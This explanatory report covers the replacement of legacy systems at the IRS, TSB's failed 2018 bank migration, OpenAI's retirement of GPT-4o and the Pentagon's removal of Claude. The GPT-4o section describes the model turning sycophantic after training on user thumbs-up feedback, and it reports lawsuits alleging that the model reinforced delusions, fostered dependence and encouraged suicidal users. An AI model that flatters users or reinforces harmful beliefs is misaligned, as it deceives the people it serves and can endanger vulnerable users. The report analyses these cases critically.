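The file needs replacing because fewer and fewer people can maintain it. The IRS wrote it in COBOL and assembly language, which spells out a processor's work in very small steps. The IRS's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* reports that new staff are increasingly unfamiliar with these old languages and that the employees who know them are eligible to retire.

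### Dates that kept moving

| Date | Plan or event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | The IRS starts work on a replacement |
| 2014 | Original deadline for replacing selected functions |
| 2021 | Deadline for those functions is now 2023, and for the whole file 2030 |
| January 2023 | GAO reports that the IRS has suspended two programmes essential to the replacement |
| May 2024 | The IRS hopes to switch to a new processing engine for the next tax season |
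| September 2024 | Deadline for the whole file is now fiscal year 2028 |
| March 2025 | The IRS pauses all its modernisation programmes |
| Mid-2025 | The new engine starts doing regular work |

By September 2024 the IRS had spent $2 billion on the replacement. *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), called the wider programme one of the most complex modernisation efforts in the federal government. The difficulty of the work caused delays, and so did several changes to the IRS's plans.

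Lack of money was not always the obstacle either. In 2022 Congress gave the IRS about $4.8 billion to modernise its systems, and the deadline for replacing the file later moved forward by about two years. The commissioner, Danny Werfel, said in Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024) that tests of the new engine would inform the decision to switch.

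In March 2025 the IRS paused its 23 modernisation programmes, and by June it had drafted nine initiatives to replace them. Its technology department lost 31% of its staff during 2025, MeriTalk reported, and the IRS closed the office that helped oversee modernisation. A deputy inspector general warned that these losses might leave the agency unable to update its processing systems for the 2026 tax season. Staff cuts hurt a replacement project badly when the few people who understand the old code must both keep it running and explain it to those writing the new version.

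Some work evidently continued despite the pause. The new engine has run two critical parts of the nightly work since mid-2025, according to the IRS's capital plan. The agency has also put into use Java rewrites of six of the steps that prepare transactions for posting. However, it lists those six steps among its work for 2026 and 2027, so they may be unfinished. It is only now due to start on the steps that finalise accounts. The IRS looks unlikely to replace the whole file by September 2028, the end of the fiscal year.

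Finishing a replacement doesn't automatically retire the old system, and an agency with no plan for retiring it can end up paying to run both. In 2023 GAO found that six of the nine IRS programmes meant to replace legacy systems had no such plan. By September 2024, ten of 15 such programmes had a full plan.

### The oldest federal systems

In 2025 GAO looked for the worst cases across the government. It asked 24 agencies to name the three legacy systems most in need of modernisation and received 69 names. It then scored them on 16 attributes, including age, security risk and operating cost, and picked the 11 with the highest scores. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) gives these counts for the 11:

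- Eight use outdated programming languages.
- Seven have known security flaws.
- Four run on unsupported hardware or software.
- Three have a complete plan for modernisation, six have an incomplete one and two have none.

The oldest system, at the Defense Department, is 60 years old and has no modernization plan. Two belong to the Treasury, which includes the IRS, and use COBOL and assembly language. GAO withheld the systems' names for security reasons, so it isn't public whether either Treasury system is the Individual Master File. The figures cover only the worst of the systems that agencies identified as their own worst, so they don't show how common such systems are.

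In its previous list, from 2019, GAO named ten critical systems that needed modernising. By February 2025 agencies had finished three, at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Defense Department, according to FedScoop. Agencies expected to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and had no date for the last.

The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on technology, about 80% of it on running existing systems. "We've been kicking this can down the road," Kevin Walsh of GAO said in a GAO podcast (2025). Officials have some reason to delay replacing these systems. GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025) reports that, for several decades, federal technology projects have too often failed, run over budget or fallen behind schedule. As in the state unemployment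 agencies, an official who approves a replacement risks being blamed if it goes wrong, and can avoid that risk by leaving the problem to a successor.

### Why TSB wanted to leave

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds' computer system. The system was stable, and TSB could have used it until 2024. But The Register (2019) put the rent at £200 million a year, and TSB hoped to save about £160 million of that by leaving. It also wanted to change its products without waiting for Lloyds, a competitor.

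In December 2014, outside advisers recommended that TSB copy the Lloyds system and hire another company to run it. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB the following year and proposed its own system, Proteo, to which it had already moved seven banks. The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of British banks, explains why TSB's move was harder. TSB needed a new version of Proteo, adapted to British banking and run in new data centres. Nobody had built a new banking platform in the UK in under three years, but TSB planned to build one and move to it in two.

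Sabadell had chosen the end of 2017 as the target, and planners worked backwards from it. In September 2017, TSB realized it would miss that date. Before it had finished a new plan, it announced that the move would take place in early 2018.

### One weekend, with no way back

TSB moved a few services early, including cash machines and its mobile app. It moved most of the rest, along with the data of its about 5.2 million customers, between April 20 and 22, 2018.

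TSB gave several reasons for doing so much at once. Moving in stages between systems run by two different companies would have been difficult and expensive, and TSB believed Lloyds opposed this. TSB also thought a single move would disturb customers least. If it had moved savings accounts before current accounts, for example, a customer with both could not have seen them together.

These are sensible reasons, but TSB's directors don't seem to have weighed them against the alternatives. Slaughter and May, the law firm that reviewed the failure, found that managers never presented the board with a full range of options, Computer Weekly reported.

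TSB also had no fallback. On April 10 its board approved formal notice to Lloyds that gave up TSB's right to a copy of the old system. After the data moved, the old system would be available for only a very short time. The directors had recognised in 2015 that they must not end up without a working system, but they planned to prevent this by making sure the new one worked before they moved.

### The test TSB left out

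The new platform used two data centres that shared the work, so one could keep running if the other failed. TSB had planned to test both together under heavy use. Around the end of February 2018, its technology staff accepted a proposal from SABIS, the Sabadell subsidiary building the platform, to test only one.

Staff worried that a full test would disrupt the services TSB had already moved. Moving those services early had let TSB learn about the platform in small steps, but it also gave staff a reason to skip the most important test. They saw the decision as purely technical, so nobody recorded it or took it to the responsible committee.

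The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how banks treat customers. Its *Final Notice* (2022) concluded that the full test would probably have found a fault that later cut off internet and mobile banking. Slaughter and May also found that TSB's trials with live accounts had been too small to show what would happen once every customer was using the new system.

Other assurances were weaker than they looked. SABIS wrote that it was ready and cited confirmations from its most important suppliers, but the confirmations were partly statements of what the suppliers expected to do. Testing ended on April 17. The next day the board considered a 972-page memo recommending the move and approved the next steps.

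### What happened to customers

TSB opened internet banking at about 6 p.m. on Sunday, April 22, and shut it down within an hour because some customers could see other people's accounts. It later found that 440 customers had been able to see the details of someone closely linked to them, such as a relative whose affairs they managed.

Internet banking and the app reopened at 2 a.m. on Monday. Customers tried to log in about 900,000 times that day. Only about 10% of attempts succeeded on internet banking, compared with 65 to 80% on the app, where nearly half of attempted payments failed. Customers who phoned waited about 90 minutes, and 70% of callers gave up. Others went to branches, where staff had trouble with card readers and printers.

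TechRadar's *TSB hit with £330m bill following major IT outage* reports that up to 1.9 million customers could not use digital banking for several weeks. The number may be right, but "several weeks" is probably too long for most of them, since the FCA found that access improved greatly on April 26. Some faults lasted much longer, and TSB did not return to normal until December 10.

The failure cost TSB £330.2 million in 2018, about two years of the savings it had hoped for. TSB (2019) attributes £125.2 million of this to compensating customers and handling their complaints, £122.4 million to extra staff and advisers for repairs, £49.1 million to fraud and other losses, and £33.5 million to lost income, mainly waived fees. TSB expected to recover £153 million from SABIS, but Sabadell owned both companies, so the group still bore the loss. TSB had also spent £417.3 million preparing for the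 move, though it received £318.3 million in related income from Lloyds.

Customers had received £32.7 million in redress by April 2019, most often £150 each. About 80,000 switched their accounts to another bank in 2018, up from 50,000 the year before.

In December 2022 the two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million. They criticised the bank's timetable, testing, preparations for a serious failure and supervision of SABIS. The PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2023). The Bank of England said this was partly because he had assured the board that SABIS was ready without properly considering whether he needed to investigate further.

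The new platform eventually worked. By early 2019, TSB could open a current account in a branch in half the time it had taken on the old system. Santander bought the bank on April 30, 2026 (Santander UK, 2026), and says TSB plans to move accounts again, this time to Santander's systems, in the second half of 2027.

### Safer methods and what they cost

One safer method is to run both systems side by side. The old system keeps serving customers while the new one processes the same transactions, and staff compare the results. If the new system fails, customers don't notice. The owner switches only when the results match, and can keep the old system as a fallback for a while afterwards.

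Comparing the old and new programs' results can be a huge job. The IRS serves about 163 million taxpayers. If the results differed for one account in 10,000, staff would have 16,300 differences to explain. Some would come from errors in the new program, and others from errors that had been in the old one for years. Some tax rules also apply only at certain times of year, so a few weeks of matching results would leave some rules untested.

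Running the old and new systems side by side is also expensive. Keeping the Lloyds system for a year after the new one opened would have cost TSB roughly £200 million in rent, while the failure cost £330 million. Assuming an overlap was certain to prevent the failure, and counting only TSB's own money, a year's overlap would have been worth buying only if the chance of failure was above about 60%. For a month's overlap, at about £17 million, the threshold would have been about 5%. This rough calculation leaves out the work of keeping the two systems synchronized, which would have needed Lloyds' help, and any harm to customers that TSB didn't compensate.

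The other safer method is to move one function at a time, as New Jersey plans to do with its unemployment system and the IRS is doing now. The team learns from each step, but someone must write, test and later remove temporary software that lets the old and new parts exchange data in the meantime. In January 2026 the IRS completed new services that create transactions for the old master file and record whether the file accepted them.

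Tax law also keeps changing during a long migration, so the IRS has to add each year's changes to the file while rewriting it. A rule that affects both old and new parts may need two sets of changes. A 15-year project is also likely to outlast several commissioners and budgets, and a new commissioner or budget can end it halfway. A one-step move avoids most of these problems, which helps explain why an organisation might accept its risk.

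### What AI translation can and can't do

AI models that read and write code could ease the shortage of people who know the old languages. IBM and Amazon, among others, sell AI tools for translating COBOL into Java. How often the old and new programs agreed on real accounts, how much work it took to resolve the differences and whether the owner has switched off the old program are more informative than how many lines the tool converted. A vendor can report the line count before anyone knows whether the new program pays the right people the right amounts.

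The IRS offers some evidence from a working system, but little about COBOL. In its capital plan, the agency reports that AI-assisted tools improved the performance of the Java code in the six rewritten steps. It doesn't credit AI with the translation itself or say how much performance improved, and it describes the code still to be converted as assembly language. The plan also supports a budget request, so the IRS had a reason to present the project favorably.

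Working out why the old code does what it does may be harder than translating it. Suppose an old tax program holds certain refunds for 14 days, and nobody remembers why. The delay might carry out a law, give another system time to catch up or work around a fault that no longer exists. An AI tool can rewrite the instruction in Java and describe exactly what it does, but the reason for it may not be in the code. The team may preserve a mistake by keeping the delay or send some refunds out wrongly by removing it. Comparing the two programs won't show whether the delay is still needed, only whether the new program behaves like the old one.

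Other rules are not in the program at all. Staff may know to correct a certain kind of record by hand, or a connected system may adjust for a recurring error. The IRS lists working out the logic of its old programs as a separate task from converting them. In its privacy assessment of the master file, the IRS answered that it had no data dictionary (a document explaining what each stored item means) on file. One may exist elsewhere, but a team replacing the master file would want easy access to it.

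New software can have the same problem. TSB let SABIS build its platform without full design documents, so the bank had no good way to check that the result matched the design, and testing became its main protection. TSB's data transferred safely, but faults in the new platform's configuration, capacity and code caused the failure that followed. Faster translation of old code would not have prevented it.

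## GPT-4o: withdrawn, restored and retired

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for the next 451 days. On August 7, 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the app. ChatGPT kept working as hundreds of millions of people were moved to the new model within days, whereas TSB's move of 5.2 million customers to a new system had failed despite years of preparation. But so many users wanted GPT-4o back that on August 8 OpenAI promised to restore it for paying customers. The company retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

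Many of those who objected had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm, agreeable manner. OpenAI had already rolled back one update that made the model too agreeable, and families would soon blame the same trait for serious harm.

### The April 2025 update

A model is sycophantic when it flatters users or agrees with them instead of answering honestly. For example, if a user plans to put their savings into a friend's doubtful business, a sycophantic model might praise their courage when it should ask about the business's accounts.

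On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. The score combines several signals, and this update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

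OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, something was clearly wrong. That night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI could act quickly because it had the earlier version to fall back on, and few people had probably come to depend on an update only a few days old.

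The rollback did not change GPT-4o's basic character. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) still described it as known for a "people-pleasing communication style".

### Removed and restored within a week

Willison (2025) pointed out that OpenAI gave ChatGPT users no notice before withdrawing GPT-4o in August. Once an account had GPT-5, old conversations with GPT-4o opened in the new model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy at the launch event.

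The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions on Reddit with some of his staff. One user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", TechRadar's *'We hear you'* reported. Ticong's (2025) *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that others cancelled their subscriptions. Altman replied that Plus subscribers could have GPT-4o back and that OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that by August 12 GPT-4o was in the menu for everyone on a paid plan, and that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

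Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on for work had been a mistake. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes him as saying that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the failure to keep GPT-4o available for a while "a miss", according to techyes' *Chatgpt 4o gpt 5 model backlash replacement*.

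The August protest mixed attachment to the old model with complaints about GPT-5's bad launch. The component that decides which version of GPT-5 should answer a question broke on launch day, and Altman said this had made the model seem "way dumber", in a post quoted by Willison (2025).

After restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI began in September to switch some sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. This let OpenAI keep offering GPT-4o while withholding it from the conversations in which sycophancy could do the most damage. Many users saw the switching as another removal and started a new petition against it.

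### Fifteen days' notice

OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement on January 29. It said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move their work, such as creative brainstorming, and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI had since given its newer models more personality and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic they were. Most people had moved to GPT-5.2, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

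Fifteen days is hardly "plenty of notice". Later in 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3, according to its *Model release notes*.

Organisations had longer to adjust. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says business and education customers kept GPT-4o until April 3 in their Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. API developers had even longer, according to the dates in OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later edition of that list.

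| Where people used GPT-4o | Announced | Access ends | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| API: the version that matched ChatGPT's | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 3 months |
| API: May 2024 version | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 6 months |
| API: August and November 2024 versions | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 3 months |

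Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that the October shutdown went ahead. Some related speech and transcription models will remain until January and February 2027.

Microsoft also sells access to GPT-4o through its Azure cloud service, with a different retirement timetable. In *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well* (Patel, 2026), a customer asked on Microsoft's forum which date applied, so they could switch before a live system failed. An anonymous reply gave March 31 or October 1, 2026, depending on the type of contract.

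In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that some users tried to keep their companion by rebuilding it through the API. But four days after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it removed the matching version from the API too. OpenAI never offered a permanent copy of the 2025 model, Wu notes, so after February 17 these users could use only the 2024 versions.

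### How many people 0.1% was

Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that 0.1% meant about 100,000 people, assuming that 100 million people used ChatGPT each day. That assumption may be too low. Windows Report's *OpenAI to Bring Back GPT-4o After GPT-5 Backlash* put the total number of users at more than 700 million in August 2025, and 0.1% of that would be 700,000. Many of those people don't use ChatGPT every day, so the actual number is probably between 100,000 and 700,000.

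Campaigners fairly objected that the percentage was misleading. Free users could not select GPT-4o, and paying users had to switch to it by hand because ChatGPT kept defaulting to GPT-5. If one user in 20 had a paid plan, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. That is still a small minority, so OpenAI was probably right that most subscribers had moved on.

The number of users affected helps explain why pressure worked in August and failed in February. In August, OpenAI upset a large part of its paying audience at once with a malfunctioning replacement. By February, the remaining users had little financial leverage. At $20 a month for Plus, 100,000 subscribers would bring in $2 million a month and 700,000 would bring in $14 million. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Altman was predicting OpenAI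 would spend trillions of dollars on data centres.

### What users said they had lost

Two studies examined posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the August removal. Two researchers read all of them. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described dependence on it for work. Both figures include the 6% that expressed both. Most of the posts fitted none of the study's categories.

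One person described losing a "partner in my creative business" without warning. Another had named their companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai also found that the 31 posts describing the change as "forced" or "imposed" were over three times as likely as others to include demands for rights or a say in the decision. With so few posts, this is only weak evidence that how the model was removed made people angrier.

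Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used an AI model to sort them by topic, by people's reasons for keeping GPT-4o and by their demands. About 23,000 posts gave a reason, and a post could give two. The most common, in 37% of these posts, was trust or an ongoing relationship with the model. Another 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers, 28% said nothing else was equivalent, and 11% cited practical help or a shared history of working together.

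GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, sorted the posts. Wu has not finished checking the results. So far, one person and five AI models have sorted a sample of 200 posts by reason, with moderate to good agreement. The other categories still need the same checks.

Both studies suggest that attachment mattered more than work, but they probably exaggerate the difference. People who join a campaign to save a model are likely to be the most attached to it, while a programmer with a failing system is more likely to ask for help on a technical forum, as Patel did. The campaign was also small. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each.

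The complaint that newer models were colder may not be accurate. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of successive GPT models, rejects it in its title and suggests that the campaign could be a form of grief.

### An attachment that could not move

In the earlier cases, people kept old software because their work would stop or suffer without it. Most GPT-4o users could continue working in GPT-5 the same day, with the same account and saved conversations. Some had to rewrite prompts they had refined over months, which is an ordinary inconvenience of switching software.

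Attachment is different because the user may not accept any replacement. A hospital can move its records from Windows XP to Windows 11 without losing them, but the person who talked to Rui could move every conversation to GPT-5 and still feel that Rui was gone. Lai found few posts about moving to another service, and only 2% of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives.

Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users were losing a support system and might grieve as they would for a friend. She thought socially isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot.

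GPT-4o was also harder to repair than Windows XP without upsetting users. A patch for Windows XP fixed a security hole that no ordinary user wanted. The warmth that people valued in GPT-4o was hard to separate from the agreeableness that worried OpenAI, so a safer version could feel worse to them. In Wu's study, about a fifth of the posts that made a demand objected to changes in the model's behaviour or to sensitive conversations being switched to another model.

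Users' attachment to the model delayed its retirement by six months, but they lacked the power to prevent it. No hospital or benefit office would stop working without GPT-4o, and its removal hurt scattered individuals most.

### What the lawsuits allege

Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits followed in November, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup* reports 13 consolidated cases. They include allegations that GPT-4o isolated users, reinforced their delusions and, in the worst cases, encouraged people who were actively suicidal. The families would have to prove these claims, including that the model caused the harm and that the users would otherwise have been safe.

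According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*, the lawsuits prompted the retirement. OpenAI did not give this as a reason. It also kept selling GPT-4o to developers and let business customers use it for longer, which it would be unlikely to do if it considered the model too dangerous for anyone. The lawsuits may still have influenced the decision without OpenAI saying so, since a company being sued has good reason not to describe a retirement as a safety measure.

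OpenAI said in a 2025 statement on making ChatGPT safer that GPT-5 had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, Wu reports.

### Did GPT-4o stay too long?

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote in November 2025 that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. He later apologised for the wording but defended the argument. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model*, he believed that GPT-4o's training had made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. He saw the campaign to save it as evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement.

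That could be true of some users, but a protest alone can't show it, because a writer who found GPT-4o useful would have signed the same petition as someone with a harmful dependence on it. Telling them apart would require comparing how users of GPT-4o and of other models fared over time.

A better argument for retiring GPT-4o earlier is that restoring it changed who used it. Before August, most people used it because it was the default. Afterwards they had to choose it and pay for it, so those who remained were probably more attached to it than the average user. If the allegations in the lawsuits are right, these were the users OpenAI had most reason to worry about.

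The same people had the most to lose from a sudden removal, which is the best argument for continuity. Lai thinks companies that build companion-like products should plan how those relationships end, for example by offering archives, optional access to old models or ways to carry part of the relationship over to a new model. Anthropic did something similar when it retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users.

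Some campaigners want OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group argued that this would be safe because OpenAI had rated the model a low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action. Those ratings don't address the harms alleged in the lawsuits. Publishing the weights would also leave OpenAI unable to redirect sensitive conversations or correct the model's behaviour. The coalition asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete the weights, but by October it had received no reply. By then 23,930 people had signed the main petition to keep GPT-4o available.

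OpenAI had good reason to bring GPT-4o back in August 2025, because it had withdrawn the model without giving people time to prepare. But it was wrong to set no end date, which left users hoping that enough pressure would save the model, and then to give them only 15 days' notice. If it had announced on August 12 that it would retire GPT-4o in 90 days, the notice it later gave for o3, users would have had six times as long to prepare and the model would have been gone three months sooner.

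## Removing Claude from the Pentagon

On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the US government to stop using Anthropic's products, including Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the military six months to remove them. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o two weeks earlier over some users' objections, but in this case the customer's leaders wanted the model gone, though many of their staff disagreed. The Pentagon reportedly stopped using Claude only in early October.

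### What each side wanted

Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. According to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026), they disagreed over whether the company could forbid certain uses of its models. Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which attack without human intervention. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and said that a vendor must not "insert itself into the chain of command". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the two limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

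When talks failed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that officials normally reserve for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The designation barred the military and its contractors from using Claude in defence work. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence work.

### How Claude became embedded

The military had used Claude on its classified networks for little more than a year. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to get a model approved for those networks, working with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on them, so people doing classified work had no real alternative, even though many other models were sold commercially.

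Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), published 12 days before the ban, quotes an official who admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government work.

Staff used Claude to search large datasets, summarise intelligence, help plan operations and write software. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said it worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It sat "on top" of existing software and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Removing it could make analysis slower or worse, but would not disable a missile.

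### What the military had to replace

Suppose an intelligence analyst receives 600 field reports a night. An automated workflow collects them from a database and sends them to Claude, which lists the place, date and equipment mentioned in each. Another program puts the results on a map, which the analyst checks in the morning.

Technicians would start with the easy part, installing a different model on the classified network. A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", and the magazine says the swap takes minutes. Taking a model away can also be quick, as Anthropic showed in June 2026 when it suspended Claude Fable 5 after a US export-control order (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*).

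The technicians would then have to connect the new model to the database and the map. The new model might write dates in another format, or guess at a location that Claude would have left blank, so somebody would have to rewrite the instructions, run them on old reports and compare the results.

Palantir's Maven Smart Systems, a platform the military uses for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, relied on many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion. One person familiar with the work told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Reuters also reported, in a March story carried by Air Force Times, that developers were unhappy about losing agents they had created to sift through large amounts of data.

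Security reviewers must approve the replacement before it can be used on a classified system. Kahn called software changes in the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the government, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Certification had also helped create the dependence, since it kept Claude's competitors off the networks while people built their work around Claude.

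The analyst's habits change last, and the heaviest users have the most to relearn. After months of use, the analyst might know that Claude tends to confuse two military units with similar names, and always check those entries. The new model might get the names right but misread dates. Kahn, who studies people's tendency to trust machines too much, worried that this risk would rise slightly early in a switch, because people would look for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

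NHS hospitals with scanners that ran on Windows XP faced similar obstacles, but their dependence had built up over a decade or more, while the Pentagon came to depend on Claude in about 15 months.

### A deadline that moved

Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27. On March 6 the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, sent commanders a memo that gave them 180 days, until September 2. On April 2 she issued an almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to September 29. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained the second memo and noted an important change, that Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk".

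The March memo told officials to remove Claude from the most important systems first, including those for nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. It allowed exemptions only for mission-critical work and only with Davies' approval, CBS News reported. The systems due to lose Claude first were therefore also the most likely to qualify for a delay.

Contractors had to certify by the deadline that they had removed Anthropic's products from their defence work, which meant finding them first. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes one person who said a contractor might struggle to show that its software contained no open-source code from Anthropic, and who expected "a flurry of waiver requests". The Pentagon made its contractors look for Claude while it was still working, whereas the Dalian railway depot had discovered its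 dependence on Flash only when its screens failed.

The United States was at war with Iran when the phase-out began, and the military kept using Claude in its operations there. In mid-March, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving those operations to other models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

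This could mean that the department didn't really consider Claude dangerous, or that it thought the risk was real but that losing the tool in the middle of a war would be worse. Amodei also said he did not want to see troops "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations", and neither side pressed for an immediate switch-off.

### Estimates and foot-dragging

Early estimates of how long the removal would take ranged from three to 18 months. The low figure is weak because it comes from an investment site, Value the Markets, whose *Pentagon Moves to Replace Anthropic’s Claude Amid Rising Tensions* described a changeover planned for three to 12 months. The high figure is better supported, but perhaps by only one source. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) attributes it to users inside the department, but much of the article repeats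 the Reuters story, in which Saunders gave 18 months as the time for certification.

Some of the people who had to carry out the order did not want to. An IT contractor told Reuters that career IT staff at the department "hate this move" because they had finally got military users comfortable with AI. The contractor considered Claude the best model and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official said colleagues were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", and some had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel. Others were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude.

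People also delayed because they expected the ban to be temporary. Some contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

Waiting for a settlement may have been a good bet for a civilian agency. By September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was calling the dispute a "kerfuffle" that was over. But the Pentagon kept its own ban, as Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*. Staff there who had waited had less time left to rebuild their work.

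Some companies found it easier to stop using Claude. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. Within days of the ban, ten start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defence work and begun replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Most of J2's companies were involved in large defence contracts, so they had good reason to interpret the ban strictly, whereas a Pentagon analyst risked much less by delaying for a month.

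### Several models in place of one

OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of the February 27 order. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reported in April that generals had also begun calling much smaller AI companies. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

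The department also expanded GenAI.mil, its separate AI portal for unclassified work, adding ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, had led the negotiations with Anthropic. In September he said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on one model, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He argued that the leading model changes every month or so, and that a military with only one supplier is stuck if that supplier falls behind.

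The dispute gave him a second reason, which is that a sole supplier has more power to insist on its terms. Several suppliers weaken that power only if they don't all insist on the same terms. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it had to amend its agreement after a public backlash. The amendment added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted, according to Scientific American. The Pentagon may therefore have replaced one restricted model with another, although the exact terms could differ in ways that matter to both sides.

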